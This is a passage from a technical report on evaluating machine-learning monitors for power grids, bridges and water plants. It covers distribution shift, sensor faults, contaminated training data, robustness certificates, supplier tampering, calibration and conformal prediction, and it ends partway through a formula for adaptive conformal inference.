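The selected fault detectors had balanced accuracies of roughly 0.83 to 0.95 on the ordinary test. Yet on the medium-voltage and double-line grids, they missed 19 to 26% of the windows containing a fault. Balanced accuracy can be high despite these misses if false alarms are rare.

The detector can still catch a fault after missing it in one window, because it evaluates the next window 5 milliseconds later. But protection has to act within milliseconds, so even a short run of misses can matter. Counting the two kinds of error separately was enough to find this problem, without any shift in conditions.

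The failures were worse on the shifted test. On the double-line grid with the local view, the selected detector's balanced accuracy was 0.499, about chance level, while the current threshold reached 0.916. The threshold also did slightly better on the New England grid, at 0.914 against 0.886.

The failed detector flagged nearly every window as a fault, including those before the fault began and after it ended. Its missed-detection rate was close to zero and its false-alarm rate close to one, which average 0.50, the same as random guessing would give. A relay that behaved like this would disconnect healthy lines.

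These collapses occurred where the random forest had been selected, as it was in eight of the twelve fault-detection tests. On the medium-voltage grid, however, selected forests still reached about 0.98 under the shift. Performance also generally stayed high where a neural network had been selected. *EvEMTBench* suggests that the new conditions may have changed the size of the signals, which the forest's summary figures depend on. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the threshold also depends on the size of the current.

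The result is a good reason to include the existing relay in every test of a learned one, though it doesn't prove that conventional protection is better in general. It also partly supports the view that only performance matters, because the shifted test is itself a performance test and revealed one of the benchmark's most serious failures without relying on an explanation or audit trail.

### An error that fell under shift

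The benchmark measures localisation error as a percentage of the line's length. On ordinary data, the selected models had an average error of 16 to 24%, or 8 to 12 km on a 50 km line. On the double-line grid with measurements from both ends, the error fell from 16.1% to 5.2% in the shifted test.

This improvement doesn't show that the model is robust. The shifted set uses one fixed operating state and places faults at only five positions, so it was less varied than the training data. Always predicting the average position from the training data gave an error of about 31% on this set, compared with 25% for faults spread evenly along a line, so the five positions were not easy to guess. The improvement probably came from the fixed operating state, because the model no longer had to separate the effect of distance from that of a changing load.

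Other localisation results got worse instead. On the medium-voltage grid with the local view, the error rose from 23.9% to 30.5%. The shifted test changes several conditions at once, so neither result can be traced to a particular change. A supplier that reports good performance "under distribution shift" should therefore also have to state which conditions changed.

### Moving a model to another grid

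The benchmark's transfer tests apply neural networks trained on the randomly generated grids to one of the four target grids, either without any training on the target or after further training on it.

| Task | No training on the new grid | After further training there |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault (balanced accuracy) | 0.87–0.98 in most cases, about 0.50 in the worst | About 0.95–0.99 |
| Naming the fault type, from 345 kV to lower voltages, both ends of the line (balanced accuracy) | 0.27–0.36 | 0.66–0.83 |
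| Locating a fault (average error) | 27–34% with one end of the line | 8–14% with both ends; about 26% on the medium-voltage grid |

Detection usually transferred well. It did worst with measurements from one end of the line and a large change in voltage, such as when a model trained at 345 kV was applied to the lower-voltage grids. Localisation from one end hardly transferred at all, judged against the 30 to 31% error that comes from always guessing the average position.

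The difference has a plausible physical explanation. A short circuit usually disturbs current and voltage abruptly on any grid. But a model also needs the electrical properties of the particular line to turn those signals into a distance, and the benchmark's models weren't given them.

Training on other grids first also did little to improve the final result. *EvEMTBench* compared models trained this way with models trained only on the target grid, in 72 combinations. The confidence intervals overlapped in 66 combinations, while the transferred model did better in four and the local model in two. A utility with no fault data of its own gets a usable detector sooner from a supplier with experience on other grids, but that experience may help very little once the utility has local data.

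All these results come from simulations. The training and target grids share the same modelling assumptions, so even a successful transfer doesn't show that a detector would work in a real substation. Real measurements pass through imperfect instruments and communication links, and real equipment varies in ways the simulations only partly include. The benchmark also contains no recordings of uneventful operation, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a detector would raise in a normal year. A detector that fails on clean simulated data is unlikely to be reliable in the field, so failures on the benchmark are more informative than successes, which leave field performance untested.

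Simulation is hard to avoid. In an earlier review of 119 studies, the benchmark's developers found that only 16% used real-world data.

### Seven things a test has to state

The benchmark puts into practice a framework by the same team. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, argue that a score means little until a study has stated seven things:

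1. **The protection task.** Detecting a fault and locating it are different problems with different costs of error.
2. **The physical system.** This includes the grid's layout and voltage, its operating range, the faults tested and whether the data are real or simulated.
3. **The measurements.** A model with synchronised readings from the whole grid has an easier task than one with a single relay.
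4. **The time allowed.** A model that waits 50 milliseconds has more evidence than one that must decide in 10.
5. **The labels and the cases that count.** Leaving out windows at the edge of a fault, for example, changes the problem.
6. **The training and validation procedure.** Related recordings must stay on the same side of the split.
7. **The results reported.** An average needs a breakdown by fault type, location or condition.

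"Accuracy and Multi-Dimensional Validation of AI for Monitoring Critical Infrastructure" tests its framework on 9,022 simulated faults from one 90 kV grid. A small neural network identified the type of fault with an average F1 of 0.991 and located it with an average error of 10.2% of the line's length. With data from one relay instead of all eight, the F1 score fell only slightly, to 0.986, but the location error rose to 22.2%. The classification results alone would have suggested that seven of the relays were unnecessary.

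The team also changed the range of fault resistance between training and testing. They trained the network on the lowest 80% of the range and tested it on the highest 20%, then did the reverse:

| | Usual test | Unfamiliar high resistance | Unfamiliar low resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault type (F1) | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| Location (average error) | 10.2% | 10.3% | 12.3% |

The network performed well, which shows that unfamiliar conditions don't always ruin a learned model. The usual test used a different amount of training data, so the small differences in results don't precisely measure the shift's effect. But only the resistance range was deliberately changed, so this result is easier to interpret than the one from the benchmark's combined shift.

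A standard formula that combines readings from both ends of the line located faults to within 2.7% on average once the signals had settled. The network's error was 19.7% with the same two relays. The formula had an advantage because it also used the line's electrical properties, the identity of the faulty line and the type of fault. However, a utility will often know the line's electrical properties and has little reason not to give them to a model.

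Oelhaf and colleagues recommend that a utility or relay manufacturer fix the task, the measurements and the time limit before anyone develops a model. The next step is to write test grids for normal, degraded and critical conditions, with a pass mark for each. The framework doesn't supply the pass marks, and it can't guarantee that the chosen conditions resemble those on a real line. Still, using it as a checklist would have prevented many of the misleading comparisons on SWaT and WADI.

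### Weather and traffic on a bridge

Power grids mostly change because people operate them differently. Bridges also change with the weather, and the effect can look very much like damage.

For a simple structure, the natural frequency is proportional to √(k/m), where k is stiffness and m is mass. Cracks and warm weather both tend to lower the stiffness, and a queue of lorries adds mass. A 5% loss of stiffness and a 5% gain in mass each lower the frequency by about 2.5%, so the frequency alone can't show whether a bridge is damaged or carrying heavy traffic. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that temperature and changes in use can hide both sudden damage and slow deterioration.

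Some of the best-known evidence comes from the Z24 bridge, which crossed a motorway between Bern and Zurich. Researchers recorded its vibrations and the weather for about a year, then deliberately damaged it before its planned demolition. Impraimakis and Palkanoglou (2025), in *A generative adversarial network optimization method for damage detection and digital twinning*, count 17 damage scenarios, including cuts to the steel tendons that held the concrete in compression. The air temperature ranged from −9 to 36 °C. According to *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022), temperature changed the bridge's natural frequencies by about 30% and damage changed them by about 7%.

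A frequency of 4 hertz would therefore change by 1.2 hertz because of the weather and by 0.28 hertz because of the damage. If the alarm limit were tight enough to detect the damage, the weather would trigger it repeatedly in a normal year. A limit loose enough to prevent these false alarms would probably miss the damage.

A monitoring system can learn what frequency to expect at each temperature and flag departures from it, but the relationship isn't always simple. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) describes how the Z24 bridge's frequencies rose in very cold weather, probably because the deck stiffened. A system trained only on data from between spring and autumn would not account for this effect, so it could flag a healthy bridge as anomalous in January. It could also miss real damage in the cold if the stiffening offset the stiffness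 lost to damage.

On another highway overpass, two surveys in different seasons, at temperatures more than 20 °C apart, found different resonances, and one mode of vibration had disappeared. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) attributes this to the deck's expansion in the heat. No correction could help a detector that relied on the missing mode, because there would be no reading to correct.

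The Z24 data are limited as a test. *Zero-Shot Transfer Learning for Structural Health Monitoring using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) explains that the 17 damage cases all date from the last month before demolition. A model trained to separate healthy from damaged readings could therefore partly be recognising that month's weather. The year of monitoring also includes only one winter, so developers who train on it have no second winter for testing. If they hold it back for testing instead, the training data contain no frost.

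Tests that cover little temperature change can make damage look easier to detect. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks* (2025) used a week of recordings from the Méndez-Núñez Bridge in October 2023 and lowered the measured frequencies to imitate four kinds of damage. The damage stood out clearly from the temperature effects, although the method also tended to point to the mirror-image part of the bridge. But temperatures vary much less in one October week than over a year, so the damage might not stand out as clearly in January.

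### A damage detector tested on new weeks

Neumann, Mendler and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions*, tested a detector on weeks that were not in its training data. They used a 50-metre concrete bridge in Hamburg that carries farm vehicles and pedestrians over a motorway. They fitted the detector to hourly readings taken by six strain sensors and a thermometer from 2 July 2023 to 17 February 2024, and then ran it until 23 March.

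The researchers couldn't damage a working bridge, so they placed sandbags in the middle of it instead. The load was 680 kg for the first ten days, 1,420 kg for the next ten and 2,160 kg for the last ten.

They compared three ways of removing the effect of temperature:

- The first removes the strongest pattern that the six sensors share, on the assumption that the weather causes it. It doesn't need a thermometer.
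- The second subtracts the average strain expected at the measured temperature.
- The third, their own, also corrects for how widely the readings scatter at that temperature and how closely the sensors move together.

An alarm limit depends on the scatter in the readings. If readings normally vary by 2 units in warm weather and 6 in cold, a fixed limit of 4 would raise false alarms all winter and miss a shift of 3 units in summer.

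The corrected readings then go into a control chart that tracks a running average, in which each new reading has a weight of 20%. A small but lasting shift builds up in the average, while the effect of a single odd reading soon fades. Neumann and colleagues set the alarm limit by repeatedly reshuffling whole days of healthy data. They give the intended average time between false alarms as 720 hours (30 days) in one place and 1,000 hours (about 42 days) in another.

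Only the third method reliably detected the added masses. The heaviest weighed about as much as a large car, almost certainly well under 1% of the bridge's own weight, so the method is very sensitive. However, detecting added mass does not show that it can detect a crack, and a method this sensitive might also respond to a trailer left on the bridge for a week.

The test provides much less evidence about false alarms. The first sandbag was placed on the bridge on 22 February, which leaves only about four days of new data from the unloaded bridge. A detector that averaged one false alarm a week would still have a better than even chance of raising none in four days. The test also didn't cover a new season, because the training data already included most of a winter.

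The training data were also sparse between 10 and 15 °C, temperatures that are common in Hamburg in spring. Neumann and colleagues had to rely more on data from neighbouring temperatures, and their estimates are less certain around 10 °C. The operational design domain for this detector should therefore list the temperatures for which it has enough data, rather than just the coldest and warmest in the dataset. Running the detector on the unloaded bridge for another full year would be a much stronger test.

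### From one bridge to another

Most bridges have no record of their own damage, so engineers may train a model on a bridge that does. In *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring*, Poole, Dervilis and colleagues (2025) explain that such a model often fails on a second bridge because the two produce differently distributed data even when both are healthy, and the classifier has learned the boundary between healthy and damaged for the first.

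Domain adaptation is meant to fix this by shifting and stretching the data from the two bridges until they match. It can fail when the new bridge has supplied only healthy data. Suppose the first bridge vibrates at 4.0 hertz when healthy and 3.6 hertz when damaged, with equal numbers of readings from each state, so its average is 3.8. The second bridge is healthy and vibrates at 5.0 hertz. If the method only matches the averages, the second bridge's healthy readings will center on 3.8, the model's boundary between healthy and damaged, and the model may classify half of them as damaged. Engineers use the term "negative transfer" for cases where data from another structure make a model worse than local data alone would.

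Poole and colleagues propose using inspections to correct the match between two bridges' data. Their method starts with data from one bridge and triggers an inspection of the other when a new reading would be especially informative. It then uses the inspector's finding as a label to realign the two datasets. They tested the method on three laboratory-scale bridges with different support positions, in a chamber that varied the environmental conditions. Combining transfer with targeted inspections reduced the number of labels needed to train a classifier.

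Poole and colleagues suggest that this could reduce inspections over a bridge's lifetime. That seems premature for bridges in service, which differ much more in age, traffic and construction than the three laboratory models do. Letting the model choose when to inspect is also risky. If it has learned a wrong boundary from the first bridge with high confidence, it may never trigger the inspection that would reveal the mistake. They acknowledge this risk, and a bridge owner could reduce it by keeping some inspections on a fixed schedule that the model can't change.

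## Testing against faulty sensors and deliberate interference

Even when a plant and its surroundings stay the same, a monitoring model can receive wrong readings because a sensor has failed or someone has tampered with the data. Its training data or the supplier's software can also be faulty. These problems need different tests. The pass marks in the table are invented examples for a water utility, because real pass marks depend on the consequences of a missed fault.

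| Condition | What the tester varies | What the tester measures | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or drifting sensors | Which sensors fail, how, how badly and for how long | Recall and false alarms, compared with healthy sensors | 80% recall with any one sensor lost, plus an alert that it has failed |
| Contaminated training data | The share and kind of bad records | The rise in missed detections on clean test data | A rise of at most 5 percentage points when 1% of records are bad |
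| Inputs altered to mislead the model | The size of the alteration and the number of sensors the attacker controls | The share of faults still caught | 80% recall when the attacker controls any two sensors |
| Compromised suppliers | The origin and integrity of models, data and updates | Whether the utility's checks stop a tampered test package | Every such package blocked, and the old version restored within an hour |

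### Missing and drifting sensors

*Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) lists the usual sensor faults as bias (a constant offset), drift, growing noise, complete failure and readings stuck at one value. Testers can add each of these to recordings of real plant faults and count how many of the plant faults the model still catches. They should also add them to recordings of normal operation, because a frozen level sensor can make the model report a leak that doesn't exist and send engineers to the wrong place.

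*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested models that forecast sensor readings, which is the first step in many anomaly detectors. It added eight kinds of fault, one at a time, to recordings from a wind turbine, an electricity transformer, an air-quality station and road sensors. For example, drift shifted readings by up to 0.75 standard deviations, and gaps removed up to half of the model's input.

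On the wind turbine data, two models slightly beat a recurrent network called GRU when the sensors were healthy, but GRU had the lowest error under the worst fault. In forecasts of the transformer's oil temperature six hours ahead, the worst fault multiplied the trained models' squared error by about six. GRU's error increased the least, by a factor of 5.6, but was still the largest among the trained models under the fault because GRU was less accurate with healthy sensors. Testers should report the error under each fault as well as the increase.

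The fault a model is meant to detect can itself distort the sensor readings. For example, a short circuit can saturate the transformers that measure current. Oelhaf and colleagues included this saturation in their tests on a 90 kV grid, along with noise and timing errors. Their neural network's error in locating a fault rose from 10.2% of the line's length on clean data to 24.4% in the worst case. The error of a model built from decision trees rose less, from 14.8% to 20.6%, making it the more accurate of the two in that case. The neural network remained better at identifying the type of fault, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.27.

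Noise tests can also be too harsh. Phung, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks*, point out that the standard for synchronised grid sensors limits measurement error to 1%. Researchers often treat this limit as a standard deviation, so they simulate a device that exceeds it in 56% of its readings. On one test grid, this mistake lowered a model's accuracy from 91.7% to 87.3%.

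### Losing sensors on a power grid

Phung and colleagues' model identifies the type of fault on a local grid from three voltage sensors. On three simulated grids, its accuracy was 90 to 97% with all the sensors working. Losing one sensor lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points on average, and losing the most important pair lowered it to 55 to 67%, compared with 33% for guessing.

In another part of the same study, losing one sensor lowered accuracy by less than one point, and on one grid accuracy even rose slightly. This is probably because the team had retrained the model on the two remaining sensors, while the larger losses came from a model still set up for three. A utility needs both figures, because the larger loss applies when the sensor fails and the smaller one only after the supplier has retrained the model.

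Which sensors matter most depends on the task. Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, removed different measurements from 9,022 simulated faults:

| Measurements lost | Fault type (F1) | Location error (share of line length) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 7.8% |
| All voltage readings | 0.99 | 13.4% |
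| All current readings | 0.99 | 20.6% |
| One of the three phases | 0.85–0.87 | about 9.8% |
| One of the three substations | about 0.99 | 9.2–15.9% |

Classification suffers most from losing a phase, probably because the fault types differ in which phases they involve, and localisation suffers most from losing the current readings. Classification stays near-perfect without any current readings, which suggests that the team retrained the model for each loss. These figures may therefore understate the errors that occur when a sensor first fails, before the model is retrained.

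The grid model in *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) replaces missing sensor readings with values from a statistical model. Its average error rose when the first sensor failed, then almost levelled off as more failed. Because the error was averaged over all combinations of failed sensors, it could be much higher for the worst combination.

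### Contaminated training data

Many detectors learn what is normal from a plant's own records, so any attack or fault in those records can teach them to accept it. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven detectors for this on SWaT. They trained each detector on normal data, then retrained it after contaminating the data in one of three ways:

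- adding randomly chosen attack readings as if they were normal
- adding the attack readings that most resembled the average normal reading
- adding mild noise to some of the normal readings

The number of contaminated readings equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of readings in the normal training data. The validation and test data stayed clean, and the team ran each experiment with three random seeds. The table gives each detector's F1 score after clean training and after training with the contamination that lowered its score most.

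| Detector | Clean training data | Worst contamination |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (a neural network that reconstructs sequences) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder (reconstructs single readings) | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.81 | 0.77 |
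| Histogram-based scoring | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Contamination nearly reversed the ranking of the eleven detectors. The five that did best on clean data took the bottom five places, and the rank correlation between clean and contaminated results was about −0.6. Adding random attack readings equal to 1% of the normal data, or about 46 minutes of attacks to 77 hours of normal operation, cut the scores of four of those five to 0.44 or less. The noise had little effect, but Ozbek and colleagues tested it at only one fairly mild strength.

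Local outlier factor, nearest neighbours and angle-based detection score a reading using the training examples closest to it. If one of those examples comes from an attack, a similar attack looks normal. PCA, histograms and isolation forests summarise the data more broadly, so a few bad readings affect the results less.

The data split probably exaggerates the reversal. For all the detectors except the LSTM autoencoder, the team divided individual readings at random, so the injected readings came from the same attacks as the test readings, often from moments before or after. This is a fair test against an attacker who repeats a recorded attack, but not against one who tries something new. The random split also gave many normal test readings a near-copy in the training data, which would have inflated the neighbour-based detectors' scores when the training data were clean.

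Training data can also be contaminated by accident, and Ozbek and colleagues mention missing labels, misaligned event times and careless merging of files as possible causes. The WADI labels in *Ti-iLSTM* appear to be reversed, which suggests that researchers make such mistakes too. A utility can test its own process by planting a marked batch of bad records and checking whether anyone removes it before training.

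### Altered inputs and robustness certificates

An attacker who can change a model's inputs may be able to find a small alteration that changes its verdict. Testers can search for such alterations themselves, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. A robustness certificate does provide a proof, for one input at a time. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define it as a number c for which

for every δ: ‖δ‖ < c ⟹ f(x + δ) = f(x)

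Here x is the set of readings, δ is the alteration, ‖δ‖ is its size and f is the model's decision. No alteration smaller than c can change the decision, whether it comes from a fault or deliberate interference.

One kind of certificate relies on a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a model's scores can change. If the bound is K, moving the input by a distance d moves the scores by at most K × d. The verdict can change only when a rival score catches up with the winning one. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed this way, the verdict is safe within a distance of margin / (K√2), where the margin is the gap between the top two scores. The √2 allows for the winner falling while its rival rises. For example:

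K = 1, "fault" scores 0.8 and "normal" scores 0.2, so c = 0.6 / 1.41 ≈ 0.42

The same margin with K = 236 would give a certificate of only 0.0018, so a confident score isn't evidence of robustness unless K is known and small. Finding a network's exact K is computationally very hard. As *LiST* (2026) explains, developers usually multiply the bounds of the individual layers, which can give a value far above the true one. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) started from such a bound, 236, and calculated tighter ones for the area around each input. This made the average certificate about six times larger for the same network.

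A certificate guarantees that a verdict is stable, but the verdict can still be wrong. A detector that always reports "normal" would be certified on every case. Testers therefore measure certified robust accuracy, the share of cases that are both correct and certified at a chosen size of alteration. If a model is correct and certified on 700 of 1,000 cases, and stays correct on 850 under every attack the testers try, its true robust accuracy is between 70% and 85%. A cautious buyer would apply the pass mark to the 70%.

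*Robust and resilience of AI systems report* (2026), from the European research programme ITEA, recommends reporting certificates alongside scores measured under attack and with sensors missing. It finds that researchers who combine several kinds of sensor now often test for missing or corrupted data, but seldom for coordinated attacks. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with comments due by 18 December. Shared terms would help buyers specify tests for such attacks, although the draft concentrates on AI agents.

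### Why a certificate may not cover a sensor fault

These proofs usually cover only small alterations, but sensor faults are often large and long-lasting. Suppose a model takes 96 readings from a sensor, scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. If the sensor reads half a unit too high throughout, the size of the alteration is 0.5 × √96, or about 4.9. That is more than ten times the 0.42 in the example, so the certificate does not cover this fairly ordinary fault.

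Attacks also differ from sensor faults in the direction of the changes they make. An attack algorithm looks for the combination of changes that misleads a particular model most, whereas a stuck sensor's error doesn't depend on the model. Windmann and colleagues left such attacks out of their benchmark for this reason. A certificate also covers combinations that could never occur, such as a tank level rising while its only inlet is shut. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a realistic attack on a control system has to be consistent with the physics of the process.

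Windmann and colleagues tested whether training models on data with small, deliberately misleading alterations helps them handle sensor faults. It made models less sensitive to faults on the wind turbine and air-quality data, where noise was the most harmful fault, but more sensitive on the road data, where missing and stuck readings mattered more. A supplier therefore can't use a test against deliberate interference as evidence that a model tolerates sensor faults, or the reverse.

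### Compromised suppliers

A utility may secure its own network well and still install a model that someone tampered with before delivery. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run a system, including its data, labels, model files, software libraries, cloud services and updates. If 50 utilities use the same supplier, one bad update can reach them all. It can also defeat two layers of protection in the same plant if both depend on that supplier.

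Ordinary accuracy tests often miss this kind of tampering, because a hidden flaw may be triggered only by an input the attacker chooses. The rule of three doesn't help either, because an attacker doesn't choose cases at random.

Testing the process around the model is more useful. Thapa and colleagues recommend checks on where components come from, controls on updates, and an AI bill of materials, which lists everything a system depends on. A utility can then send a harmless package with an invalid signature through its normal update process and see whether the checks stop it. Unlike the other tests in this section, this one doesn't measure the model's performance, so an accuracy score can't replace it.

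### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

In the SWaT comparison, the more robust detector was less accurate on clean data. PCA had an F1 of 0.81, against 0.88 for the LSTM autoencoder, and missed 31% of attack readings instead of 20%. (The two detectors used different data splits, so the gap is approximate.) Under contamination, however, PCA's lowest F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.44 for the autoencoder. Judged by F1 alone, PCA would be the better choice if the chance of such contamination exceeded about one in six. A utility with carefully checked records might reasonably choose the autoencoder.

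That comparison involves two different models, but Windmann and colleagues measured the effect of changing one part of a single model. They added a step that rescales each stretch of input by its own average and spread. On the transformer and road data, this lowered the ordinary error but raised the error under the worst fault. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since averaging the forecasts of several models generally reduced both errors.

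Certificates have a drawback that better engineering can't remove. If a healthy reading has a certificate of 0.42, any faulty reading within that distance will also get the verdict "normal". Early damage often changes the readings only slightly, so a model with large certificates could miss a crack until it had grown. The Hamburg bridge detector that responded to sandbags is useful because small changes affect its verdict. A monitor for slow damage should have a certificate no larger than the smallest change its owner needs to detect.

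### Do access controls make these tests unnecessary?

Plant engineers can object that an intruder able to alter dozens of sensor readings at once has already got past the fences, locked cabinets and network barriers. Someone with that much access could often operate the valves directly, without misleading a model. On this view, the utility would do more good by spending its money on keeping intruders out than on certificates.

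This is a good argument for a model that predicts wear on a pump in a well-isolated plant. It is much weaker for an attack detector, which is meant to catch intruders after those barriers have failed. If nobody could reach the sensors, the detector would be unnecessary. Sensors on bridges and power lines are also often outdoors, where a locked control room doesn't protect them.

Access controls don't prevent sensor drift or mislabelled training data, and they allow updates from an authorised supplier. Thapa and colleagues add that operators have traditionally assumed that networks are separated when securing infrastructure, and that newer AI systems with outside connections weaken this assumption. Every monitoring model therefore needs the sensor-fault tests and checks on its training data and updates. Tests with deliberately altered inputs can be reserved for models that have to detect intruders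 or whose sensors an outsider could reach.

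## Measuring confidence and deciding when not to answer

A monitoring model will sometimes be wrong in service, however carefully the utility tests it. These errors do less harm if the model reports low confidence in them, because the operator can then pass those cases to a person. Most models produce a confidence score with each verdict, but accuracy and F1 don't measure whether that score is reliable, so it needs a separate test.

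### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it raises 1,000 alarms at 95% confidence, about 950 of them should be real. If only 800 are, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort a model's outputs into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and take a weighted average:

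ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. The table adds two invented bins to the example.

| Stated confidence | Alarms | Real | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 600 | 420 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 400 | 220 | 55% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 9 points, usually written as 0.09. This average understates the calibration error in the top bin, where operators are most likely to act without checking, so a buyer should also ask for the error in each bin.

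A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. Of the 2,000 alarms, 1,440 are real, so a model that assigned 72% confidence to every alarm would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which alarm to check first.

Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026) compares several diagnosis methods, two of which have average accuracies of 89.7% and 89.8% on one group of tests but expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.107 and 0.058.

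Such a difference can change what an operator should do. Suppose stopping a plant costs $90,000 and running it with a real fault costs $100,000, so stopping is cheaper only if the fault is more than 90% likely. Two equally accurate models raise the same 1,000 alarms, of which 800 are real, but one assigns each alarm 80% confidence and the other 95%. An operator who trusts the 80% figure keeps the plant running, at an average cost of $80,000 per alarm, while one who trusts the 95% figure stops it every time, at a cost of $90,000 per alarm.

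Developers can often correct overconfidence after training. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. But a correction fitted to ordinary data may not work in other conditions. In tests of satellite image classifiers, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling barely changed the ECE under heavy cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such corrections can make calibration worse under severe shift. Calibration therefore has to be tested under changed conditions, even when the ECE on held-out data is good.

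### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range or set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It works with any model. Suppose a model predicts the level of a water tank and the utility wants intervals that are right 95% of the time:

1. **Calibration set.** The utility sets aside 199 healthy readings, taken on different days, that played no part in training.
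2. **Score.** For each reading, it calculates how far the prediction was from the measured level.
3. **Quantile.** It sorts the 199 scores and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here n is 199 and α, the permitted error rate, is 0.05, so it takes the 190th smallest. Say this score is 6 cm.
4. **Interval.** If the model now predicts 2.40 m, the interval runs from 2.34 to 2.46 m.

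The method relies on exchangeability, which means that the calibration readings and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of 200 places in the ranking, and it has a 190 in 200 chance of being among the lowest 190. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the general guarantee, whose upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal:

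1 − α ≤ probability that the interval contains the truth ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Researchers call this probability coverage. In the example it is between 95% and 95.5%.

A utility could raise an alarm whenever the measured level fell outside the interval. With one reading a minute, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 72 false alarms a day. Lowering the rate to one in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 calibration readings, because with fewer readings, the required position would be beyond the end of the list.

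For classification, the method gives a set of possible labels. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses it to diagnose faults in the circuits that detect trains on a stretch of track. At 99% confidence, a set with one failure type means the diagnosis is fairly certain, and if the set has two, the maintenance crew still knows which parts to bring.

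Standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all cases. In *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026), standard conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the true value in 76% to 98% of cases, depending on the predicted strength of the steel. Calibrating each strength group separately brought coverage in all four groups to between 92% and 94%, but the resulting intervals were on average 12% wider than those of another method that adapts to difficult cases.

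Calibration data, like test data, have to be split by asset. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) predicted the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines with 95% intervals. Coverage on new engines was 96% when they calibrated on whole engines that the model hadn't trained on. It fell to 90% when they split each engine's readings between training and calibration, because the model's errors were smaller on engines it had trained on, which made the intervals too narrow for new ones.

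### When the season or the equipment changes

Readings from summer and winter aren't exchangeable if the model makes larger errors in winter. Suppose the tank model's errors follow a normal distribution and its 95% intervals cover exactly 95% of readings. If cold weather doubles the spread of the errors, the same intervals cover only 67% of readings. If instead a replacement sensor reads one standard deviation too high, the intervals cover 83%.

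Lawal and colleagues measured this effect with 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. On ordinary held-out data, every conformal method covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

One of the datasets comes from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian street. The models were trained on data through November and tested on data from December to March. In each of those months, the intervals from one conformal method contained 86 to 93% of readings. Those from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that widens its intervals away from its training data, contained only 69 to 74%. Both methods had covered at least 93% of held-out readings from before December, so the drop could not be seen in that earlier test.

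The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. If too few do, it gives no interval at all.

| Shift | Answered, ordinary data | Coverage, ordinary data | Answered, after shift | Coverage, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output in hotter weather than any in training | 100% | 95% | 5% | 93% |
| Air-quality sensor in its first winter | 100% | 95% | 32% | 95% |
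| Jet engine with a new type of fault | 100% | 95% | 63% | 97% |
| Concrete older than any in training | 99% | 95% | 3% | 67% |

Coverage in this table counts only the cases the method answered. On the power plant data, coverage stayed close to its target because the method declined almost every case, which is reasonable when the calibration data contain no comparably high temperatures. The result on the concrete data shows that even the few remaining answers can be unreliable, though it rests on only about eight answers per run.

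Adaptive methods adjust the intervals while the model is running. In Gibbs and Candès's *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), the working error level α_t changes after every prediction:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

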